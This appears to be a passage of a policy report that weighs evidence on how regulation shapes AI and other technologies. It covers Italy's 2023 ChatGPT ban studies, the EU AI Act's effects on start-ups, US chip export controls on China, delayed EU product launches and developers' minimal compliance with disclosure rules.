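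But regulation was not the only obstacle. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. British supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients in the late 1990s, after the mad cow disease crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. Public opposition kept GM foods off the shelves and also led to the strict rules, so a comparison of Europe and America measures the combined effect of the opposition and the rules. The rules largely kept GM farming out of Europe, but European farmers kept feeding their animals imported GM soya.

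Approval costs also affected which crops companies worked on. In a 2011 survey of large seed companies, a new GM trait cost $136 million on average to bring to market, including $35 million for regulatory tests and registration. The consultancy Phillips McDougall ran the survey for CropLife International, an industry group with a reason to stress such costs, but even a much lower figure would favour big companies and widely planted crops such as maize over vegetables with small markets.

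### Aviation and the market for safety

Supporters of strict rules reply that safety regulation can create a market, and aviation is their best example. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) describes aviation's safety regime as one of the most robustly enforced and internationally consistent. The American aviation industry itself lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the federal government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. Its leaders thought fear of crashes was keeping passengers and investors away.

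Passenger numbers grew quickly afterwards, but that is weak evidence that the rules caused the growth. The government was also paying airlines to carry mail, Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying popular, and manufacturers were building much better aircraft. No comparable country developed a large airline industry without safety rules, so nobody can measure how many passengers the rules attracted. Air travel probably could not have reached its present size with the accident rates of the 1920s, but airlines had their own reasons to reduce accidents.

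The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much certification depends on the regulator's checks. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's staff do much of the certification work. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months from March 2019. A private certifier for AI that depended on developers for its income could fail in the same way.

The argument also works better for aircraft than for AI because passengers are among the first to die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to want certified planes. In the earlier hospital example, the model's customer was the criminal, not the victim. Certification might persuade a bank to adopt an AI system that could lose the bank's own money, but it would do much less to make customers demand protection for strangers.

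### What carries over to AI

The GDPR may be a poor guide to other AI rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules spread abroad, points out that data protection can require a company to treat its input data differently. A developer that changes its training data changes the whole model for customers everywhere. But if a rule covers only one use, such as hiring, the developer can switch off that use in Europe and leave the model unchanged.

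The effect of a rule depends partly on how fast the technology develops. A reactor takes years to build, so a rule that changes halfway through can ruin the project, while an AI developer can often meet a new requirement in its next model a few months later. But a year's delay matters little to a plant that will run for 40 years, while it could erase an AI developer's entire lead. Fast development also limits what researchers can learn. The venture capital study followed investors for 19 months after enforcement began, and a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

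Which precedent fits an AI developer depends on the cost of entry. A single programmer can write an app, so a legal bill of a few thousand euros may be enough to prevent it. The same is true for many small companies that build products on top of someone else's model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and paperwork adds little to that. Nuclear power is the closer precedent for frontier developers, because the expensive rules there were the ones that delayed construction or forced changes to the work.

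Seeds are easier to copy than nuclear reactors, and Brazil's early restrictions on GM soya failed in the south of the country because farmers planted seed smuggled from Argentina. The government legalized the crop in stages from 2003. AI models with downloadable weights are even easier to copy, so rules on their release can do little once the weights are public. Rules on the companies that train the models or sell access to them do not have this weakness.

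Frontier AI, like airliner manufacturing, has only a few leading firms, which makes it easier to supervise but harder to study. The GDPR studies needed thousands of deals or millions of apps to separate the effect of the law from chance. With so few frontier developers, one company's decision to delay a product for its own reasons could be mistaken for the effect of a law.

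## Natural experiments with AI rules

There are only a few frontier developers, but millions of people use their products and thousands of start-ups build on them. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how AI rules affect these larger groups. They look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes the rules for one group but not for a similar one. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is the closest to a clean case.

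### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority found that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. The ban is well suited to difference-in-differences because it came suddenly and covered the whole country, while neighbouring countries with the same privacy law kept access.

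Several of the studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, because it records the time of every public change. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

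That figure measures the chance that a programmer publishes a finished version of some software on a given day, which is much narrower than output. The chance is normally 2.4 percent and fell by 1.2 percentage points, so out of 1,000 programmers, about 12 would have published something that day instead of 24. The drop appeared only among users who list an employer or other organisation on their profile, and even those users' total activity on the site did not change.

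It may also have been chance. The paper's main results contain 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering four measures of activity, two groups of programmers and two periods. Only this one is statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, 16 tests at the usual 5 percent standard would produce 0.8 false positives on average.

The ban was easy to evade. Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose in Italy, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. In about 15,000 posts on X about the suspension, opinions were mostly negative and users helped one another get around it. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers published less software because they were busy getting around the ban.

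Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the first and reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared the four business days before the ban with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians became about a third less likely to resolve a reported problem on a given day.

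Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT. On an average day about 23 percent of them did some productive work on the site, and the ban raised this share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users suggested. The same comparison showed no such pattern for the week before the ban or the week before Easter a year earlier.

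One explanation is that ChatGPT was bad at programming. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Beginners may have lost more time to such errors than they saved. The chatbot may also have distracted them, which the data cannot rule out. Coding models are much better now, so a ban today would probably harm beginners much more.

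Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, measured productivity by counting the projects, code changes and proposed edits that each of 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal made per week over 16 weeks. During the ban, this count fell by 6.4 percent in Italy relative to the other two countries. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users' productivity did not change significantly.

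| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period | Main measure | Overall effect of the ban | Effect on newer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 days before, 2 after | Published software that day | Down about 50%, only for users with an affiliation | Not significant |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 days before, 4 after | Any productive work that day | Not significant | Up about 8% |
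| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Number of productive actions per week | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

### Why the coding studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. But the length of the period cannot fully explain why the two studies differ. In Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates, Italian output was already down by 8 percent in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall change. The estimated fall then shrank to about 3 percent in the second week and 1 percent in the third, neither distinguishable from zero, before returning to 7 percent in the fourth.

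The studies also measure productivity differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's second study mainly records whether a programmer did anything productive on a given day. A programmer who drops from 20 changes a day to 15 looks unaffected on that measure, but counting the changes would show a 25 percent fall. This could explain why only one team found an overall fall. It does not easily explain why newer users did better in one study and worse in the other, especially as Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly the same pattern when they use counts.

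The two teams also define "newer users" differently. One team counts everyone who joined in 2017 or later, about half the sample, and the other counts only the newest quarter. Both results could be right, because real beginners may have depended on ChatGPT while people with a few years' experience were better off without it.

Another of Bonabi and colleagues' findings raises a doubt about their comparison. Italians did not review less code, report fewer bugs or join fewer discussions during the ban, but after it ended they did 9.6 percent more of these activities than before it began. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the increase to regained access. But Italians had the same access in February as in May, so regaining it should only have returned them to their earlier level. Something else may have changed in Italy that spring, and it could also have affected the estimates for the ban period.

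The teams even disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe yet, with Bard arriving in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Both teams agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages with and without Copilot support, so few people seem to have switched to it.

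I put more weight on the 6.4 percent figure than on the 50 percent figure because it comes from a larger sample, a longer period and a broader measure. The true average effect could still be close to zero.

### What the ban did outside programming

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a more convincing comparison group. They compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company affected both. The Italian analysts used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the buying and selling prices of shares also widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

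*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Lost work can hardly explain so large a difference. If investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would cost it 7.7 percent of one year's profit, or about 0.5 percent of its value. Either investors feared that the ban would last or spread, or the exposed companies had other problems that month.

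Effects on consumers were harder to detect. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy, Germany and France. Its results suggest that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews people wrote on desktop computers.

These findings don't show how a rule affects AI development, because the ban only kept Italians from using a product that the American company OpenAI had already built, and OpenAI could continue its research. Four weeks was also too short for employers to cancel projects, hire more programmers or move abroad, and they had little reason to if they expected the ban to end soon. If a ban lasted for years, people would find more substitutes but would also miss every later improvement, so the effect of a permanent ban could be larger or smaller than 6.4 percent.

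Italy's ban changed ChatGPT a little. Before the service returned to Italy, OpenAI gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training and began asking Italian users to confirm their age. Italy, which has a large market, got these concessions in a month without an AI law.

### Start-ups after the AI Act proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its first duties did not apply until 2025. Most studies of the Act therefore measure how people reacted to the prospect of the law.

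The strongest evidence that the EU's proposed AI law did harm concerns start-ups. A student thesis compared the EU with the United States using Crunchbase, a commercial database that listed more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. After the proposal, the number founded in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States. The decline also appeared in several further checks, some of which included the rest of the world. The GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect in the same data. The decline after the AI proposal fits the claim that rules slow development or drive it away, and uncertainty about what the final law would require is a plausible reason.

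But the American AI boom could produce the same result without any law. Europe had much less venture capital than the United States long before the proposal. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), venture capitalists invested about €6.5 billion in the EU in 2016 and €39.4 billion in the United States. A constant gap doesn't affect a difference-in-differences estimate, but a boom that widens the gap biases it.

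Suppose that founders start 1,000 AI companies a year in the EU and 2,000 in the United States. A breakthrough then excites investors everywhere, and because American investors have more money, the numbers rise to 1,200 and 3,000, increases of 20 and 50 percent. If the EU also adopted an AI law that year, a researcher comparing the two growth rates would conclude that the law had reduced EU growth by 30 percentage points, even if it had no effect.

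The start-up data cover the boom that followed ChatGPT's release. One way to reduce the problem would be to look only at the 19 months between the proposal and ChatGPT's release. Another would be to compare start-ups within the EU. If the Act deterred founders, the number of start-ups working on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, should fall more than the number working on video games. Both types would face the same shortage of European capital.

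Gaps in the database could also explain part of the decline. Young companies often enter such databases only after they raise money or attract attention. If that takes longer in Europe, recent European start-ups will be missing more often than American ones, and the newest years will look worse for Europe than they were.

Amounts invested are an even less reliable measure than the number of companies, because a few very large deals account for most of the money. AI has attracted nearly half of all venture capital worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts the share of such "mega-deals" at about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. It also shows that the figures depend heavily on how Europe is defined. In 2025, computing infrastructure received 65 percent of AI venture capital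 in Europe as a whole but only 28 percent in the EU's member states.

### Devices, patents and share prices

The evidence on medical devices is less discouraging. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined six years of data on approvals of AI medical devices, patents and venture capital. They found no lasting, statistically significant change after the Act was proposed, except in data from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), in which the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

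Timing makes this result hard to interpret too. A separate EU regulation tightened the rules for all medical devices from May 2021, a month after the AI Act was proposed. If approvals had fallen, researchers could not have told which law was responsible. Devices also take years to develop, so many of those approved after the proposal were already well under way by then. Medical companies are also used to proving their products are safe before selling them, so they are a poor guide to software companies that have never had to do so.

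In the same paper as their GDPR results, Tomić and Dragičević report that AI patent applications in 2021 were 98 percent above the 2016 to 2020 average in the EU and 79 percent above it in the United States. But 2021 is the only year they have after the proposal, and many of that year's inventions must predate it. When they compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries, the EU was 3.8 percentage points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce.

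The EU was also spending heavily on the technologies it planned to regulate, including through a €43 billion programme for computer chips. Subsidies and rules increased so closely in step that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects. The patents are therefore weak evidence that the Act encouraged invention, though they are some evidence that the proposal did not cause an immediate collapse.

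The same paper tests whether Europe loses its AI inventors to American companies. In 2022, companies and other applicants in the EU filed about 98 AI patents for inventions made by people living in the United States, and American applicants filed about 77 for inventions made in the EU. This suggests that American companies are not taking European inventions on a large scale. But these figures are weak evidence about emigration, because a researcher who has moved from Paris to San Francisco counts as an American inventor.

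Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap between EU and American research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explain between a third and a half. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 percent. They measure strictness with an OECD index of general product-market rules, which was not designed to capture the AI Act's requirements for developers.

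Share prices react faster than patents or start-ups. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), looks at share returns around the day of the April 2021 proposal. Companies that had a large presence in the EU and were rapidly hiring AI staff earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies that worked on high-risk AI and for those with earlier compliance experience. Investors apparently expected companies used to European rules to cope better with new ones.

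This result compares companies with each other, so it does not mean that investors thought the Act was good for the industry. It is also compatible with a fall in new start-ups. If complying with a law is costly for newcomers and easier for experienced firms, founders may stay away while established companies gain market share, as several GDPR studies found. The paper reports that companies expanding in AI with strong ties to the EU increased the share of their revenue from the EU when their competitors had weaker ties there.

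Some more dramatic estimates deserve little weight. *AI in Business* (Ion 2025), a master's thesis, uses Britain as a comparison and estimates that AI adoption in French businesses was 35 percentage points lower after the AI Act took effect than it would have been without it. But the Act had barely begun to apply, and the estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Its sign also changes from positive to negative when control variables are added. The adoption figures come from a dataset on Kaggle, a site where anyone can post data, and are hard to reconcile with a British government survey cited in the thesis, in which only 15 percent of businesses used AI in September 2024.

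*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), another IMF paper, calculates that regulation could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 percent. The calculation assumes that the rules halve the exposure to AI of the tasks, occupations and sectors they cover, but nobody has measured such a fall. The expected gain is only about 1 percent over five years, so losing 30 percent of it would make Europe about 0.3 percent less productive than it would be without the rules.

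### Police data and Chinese facial recognition

Governments can also influence AI development by controlling what developers need, such as data and chips. China's police forces own large collections of surveillance video and hire private companies to build facial-recognition systems. A company with a contract can often train its software on video that no private customer could provide.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) uses differences between police contracts to measure how access to government data affects innovation. Some police agencies have many more cameras than others, so some contracts give companies much more data. Using records of public-security contracts and new software registrations, the study compares how companies' output changed after they won data-rich or data-scarce contracts. Companies that won data-rich contracts went on to develop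 substantially more software for commercial customers than those that won data-scarce ones.

The comparison between two kinds of contract is the study's main strength. Any police contract brings a company money, experience and official approval. If those were all that mattered, both kinds of contract should have had similar effects. The remaining worry is that agencies with many cameras may differ in other ways, such as being in richer cities, where a company can also find more private customers.

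*AI-tocracy*, a related paper by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), found that local unrest led police agencies to buy more facial-recognition systems, and that suppliers produced roughly 50% more software in the two years after winning a government contract. The state's wish to control protest therefore helped to build a commercial industry.

This supports the claim that governments can redirect AI research. The GDPR pushed some inventors toward methods that need less data, while Chinese police made surveillance video plentiful and companies built products that used it. But the Chinese case provides little evidence about whether state direction would help a country lead in general-purpose AI. Surveillance video is ideal for recognizing faces, but developers of language models need text, code and computing power, which the police have no special supply of.

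### American limits on chips

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting computing power. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. The American company Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 calculated about as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed, so it remained legal until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

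The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company worked within the chips' limits. The model has many specialized parts and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each fragment of text. DeepSeek also limited how far data had to travel between groups of chips, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved.

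DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes staff, failed experiments and chip purchases. Many people took the low figure as proof that export controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. Some of this efficiency probably was a response to the controls, particularly the methods for coping with slow connections between chips. But every developer has a reason to save computing power, and V3 is a poor test of the later rules because it was trained on H800 chips, which were legal when the controls began. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

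Chinese developers have also found computing power elsewhere. They can rent chips in data centres abroad or use Chinese-made chips, mainly from Huawei, and some buy smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because that range is so wide, it is hard to say how much the controls reduced China's supply.

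Distillation is another way to reduce the need for chips. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it benefits from computing power that somebody else paid for. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

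Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese developers have an interest in the second account, and American officials have an interest in the first, because it implies that the chip controls would have worked better if American companies had guarded their models.

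Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that by late 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap may be longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models in general were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Neither estimate includes models that companies keep for internal use.

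The three-month gap shows that four years of controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. The controls may still have had an effect, since China might otherwise have caught up completely or taken the lead. Raschka's figures also give reason to doubt that chips alone explain the gap. Amazon faced no export controls, yet its model, the best American open one, was about six months behind, twice as far as the Chinese one.

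Researchers cannot observe a China without chip controls, but they could compare Chinese developers with each other. Some bought many Nvidia chips before the rules tightened in October 2023, and others bought few. If the controls matter, the companies with small stocks should have fallen behind afterwards or turned more to distillation. Changes in American policy would complicate this test. In 2025 alone, the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, then allowed it again, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. A developer that expected the rules to loosen again had a reason to wait for better chips instead of adapting to the ones it had.

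## What developers report and do under different rules

Figures on start-ups, patents and chips can't show why a company held back a product. Researchers can ask the company, but a developer that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulation. Researchers can check its answer against what it launches and when.

### A survey of small technology companies

In October 2025 the news site Semafor reported that a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, while 60 percent had not (Rachyl Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The data came from the App Association, a trade group that had commissioned a European and an American survey from the polling firm TechnoMetrica.

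TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) gives the original European results. Owners and senior managers of 557 technology companies, each with at most 250 employees, answered online between 26 August and 7 September 2025. TechnoMetrica found them through online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, so the companies are not a random sample. About half of the companies develop AI. The figure on features therefore comes from roughly 280 developers, about 100 of whom said they had to "remove or downgrade features to comply with EU regulatory requirements".

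That phrase covers very different changes. Of the developers who made them, 63 percent mentioned data handling, 61 percent safety checks, and 33 percent new or longer disclaimers. A chatbot that stops storing customers' medical details might count as downgraded, though its customers may prefer the change.

The AI Act can explain few of these changes, because its high-risk duties had not taken effect and its duties for general-purpose models were about a month old. Older laws such as the GDPR, or preparation for the AI Act, are more likely causes. Some of the complaints may not be specific to Europe. In the two surveys, 58 percent of European developers blamed regulation for late launches, but so did 44 percent of American developers, who faced no general federal AI law.

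The App Association campaigns against European-style regulation, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of its funding. A sponsor can influence a survey by helping to shape the questions and choosing which results to publicise. When TechnoMetrica asked AI users how regulation affected adoption, the reported answers ranged from blocking it completely to having no effect. Together with the "unsure" answers, these add up to 100 percent, so the reported results have no category for users who thought regulation had helped.

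Other questions in the same survey did allow that answer. Sixty-one percent expected regulation to speed up adoption by creating clarity and trust, and 59 percent thought additional rules would strengthen innovation. The App Association's own report on the survey mentions neither result.

That report also contains a serious error. The App Association calculated that delays cost the average small technology company in Europe $109,000 to $375,000 a year. The higher figure is 17 percent of the median company's revenue. Most of it consists of savings that companies supposedly missed because AI tools reached them late. The formula starts with yearly running costs of $1.75 million and multiplies them by four shares:

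- 85 percent of companies save money with AI.
- 60 percent face delays.
- 50 percent of the savings depend on the delayed models.
- 70 percent of the lost savings cannot be recovered through workarounds.

The formula leaves out how much companies save, which was a median of 8.9 percent of costs in the survey. Including it reduces the lost savings from a 12-month delay from $313,000 to about $28,000, and the range for the total falls to between $38,000 and $90,000.

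Respondents' expectations can also bias their answers. A manager usually can't tell why an AI tool arrived late, and one who has read for years that Brussels slows innovation may blame regulation. Managers who expect politicians to read the results may exaggerate. The hopeful answers are similarly weak, because the 61 percent were predicting what rules would do.

Other surveys also have sponsors with a stake in the results. ActuIA, a French news site, describes an earlier survey by AI Austria and other national AI associations, which warned that the AI Act could make Europe less competitive and reduce investment there.

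### How often AI products come late

The best evidence on what developers do comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain.

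These figures look much milder than those of the App Association, which reported that 60 percent of small companies got AI tools late. Both can be true, since a company that uses ten tools would report a delay if one of them was late. Three-quarters of the companies that reported delays called them minor. GovAI found only one period when EU users had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. That model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, reached the EU as a web app 71 days late, though European developers could build products on it from the first day.

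Regulation seems to cause most of the delays. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for models trained on personal data and for those that handle images, sound or video. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. GovAI also had to judge causes from public sources, including the companies' own explanations.

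Britain is a useful comparison because its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, how officials apply a rule can matter as much as its text. Language may also explain part of the difference, since a product that works in English is ready for Britain but not for most of the EU.

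Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or Britain, although some models went only to selected customers. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation. Further delays are possible because the EU is reviewing its copyright rules, which could make the most advanced models harder to get if officials apply them too rigidly (Euronews, 2026).

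The table shows some of the best-known cases.

| Product | Company's stated reason | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, an assistant | Irish regulator's request in June 2024 not to train on Europeans' posts yet | A text-only version arrived in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act (June 2024) | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US launch |
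| Meta's Llama models that process images | "Unpredictable" European regulation (July 2024) | Licence for the September 2024 models excluded EU companies and residents |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Digital Markets Act (June 2026) | Still missing in early November 2026 |

In both of its cases, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple cited "regulatory uncertainties" when it announced the first delay, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) thought the link between Apple's concerns and the delay remained unclear.

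Apple and the European Commission disagree about what is delaying the EU release of Siri AI, a more capable version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple says the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to let rivals' assistants use the same features safely, and wanted to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale. The Commission rejected both the intermediary and the phased introduction, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. A Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing" in the law stops Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had merely asked for an exemption that would have put rival assistants at a disadvantage (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other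 for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)).

A third explanation, suggested by mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), is that the law was a pretext and Siri AI was unfinished, with many languages still missing. But Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says that Europeans would get Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. The Commission has applied the law's platform duties to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's. An unfinished product would presumably be late on all these devices, so the law probably affected Apple's decision. This doesn't show whether Apple could have complied in time. Apple wants the law changed, and disappointed customers might help it pressure the Commission.

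Meta has a similar interest. In a submission to an EU review of digital rules, it listed "significant product delays" and services it had never launched in Europe. In the most recent case, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the EU on 7 December, two weeks after Britain. Britain has neither the AI Act nor the EU's Digital Markets Act but still waited about 11 weeks, so those two laws can directly account for only the last two weeks of the EU's wait.

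### One product or several

In these cases, developers mostly split their products, which is cheap to do with software. If the Brussels effect were strong, they would have changed their products everywhere to satisfy the EU. Apple split its product by region and device, and Meta used its licence. After Italy banned ChatGPT, OpenAI offered its new objection form to Europeans.

These cases are a biased sample, however. Delayed launches get into the news, but if a developer quietly changed its model for all markets, the launch would appear in GovAI's data as an ordinary release. The 89 percent of releases that reached the EU on time could include many such changes or none. Researchers could look for them by testing the same model from Paris and from Chicago. If the model met an EU-only requirement in both cities, that would be some evidence for the Brussels effect.

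The effects of disclosure rules cross borders more easily. Once a developer has published a summary of its training data to comply with EU rules, an author in California can read it too.

Governments may also end up with similar laws because they copy the same companies' practices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American policy institute CSIS, compares state bills with the AI Act and with developers' voluntary frameworks. It finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Some of the EU's apparent influence on state laws may therefore have started with the developers.

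### Following the letter of a rule

A company can also stay in a market and follow a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion, in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. Their taxonomy covers conduct that is lawful and costs less than full compliance but goes against the AI Act's intent. By one estimate, full compliance can cost up to €400,000 for a single system.

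Suppose a company sells software that grades school exams, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The company could try to leave the Act's scope by having a teacher confirm every grade and arguing that the software doesn't act autonomously. The teacher's check may protect pupils very little, because people tend to trust a computer's advice too much. The company could also claim an exemption by presenting a trial in schools as scientific research, or aim for a category with lighter duties by marketing the software as a general-purpose model that can also grade exams.

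Yew and colleagues present these as hypotheses because the law was so new that little avoidance of it had been documented. They rely partly on precedents from other industries. For instance, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the rules.

The evidence is better on the duty to publish a summary of training data. By the time the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, a research group at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 others missing (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The missing summaries may break the law, but the published ones show how a developer can formally comply while revealing little. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive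 of web pages, but not which version. The archive changes with each new collection, so a newspaper still can't tell whether its articles were in the training data.

Some developers' technical documents are just as vague. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes descriptions by OpenAI and Mistral that name only broad types of data, such as public information from the internet and licensed data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* finds that open-source developers disclose more. Large developers may write as little as the law allows to protect trade secrets or avoid copyright lawsuits.

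Compute thresholds seem easy to avoid, because a developer could stop a training run just below the limit. Yew and colleagues suggest it could also distil a small model from a large one, or spread training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total compute. They give no example of a developer doing any of this to escape the AI Act.

Researchers could test whether developers are avoiding the threshold by counting the models just below and just above it. If 20 models used slightly less than 10²⁵ operations and only five used slightly more, developers would probably be avoiding the threshold. But many developers keep the amount of computation used in training secret, and outside estimates that are wrong by a factor of two would hide the pattern.

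A model can also fall below the threshold for other reasons. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek's shortage of chips is enough to explain this. Frontier developers have little reason to stay below the threshold, because they would fall far behind their rivals. Companies a little behind the frontier should be the most tempted to do so.

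### Promises kept and withdrawn

Under self-regulation, developers can change their own rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

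Developers have kept their promises less reliably when doing so could make them lose their lead. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

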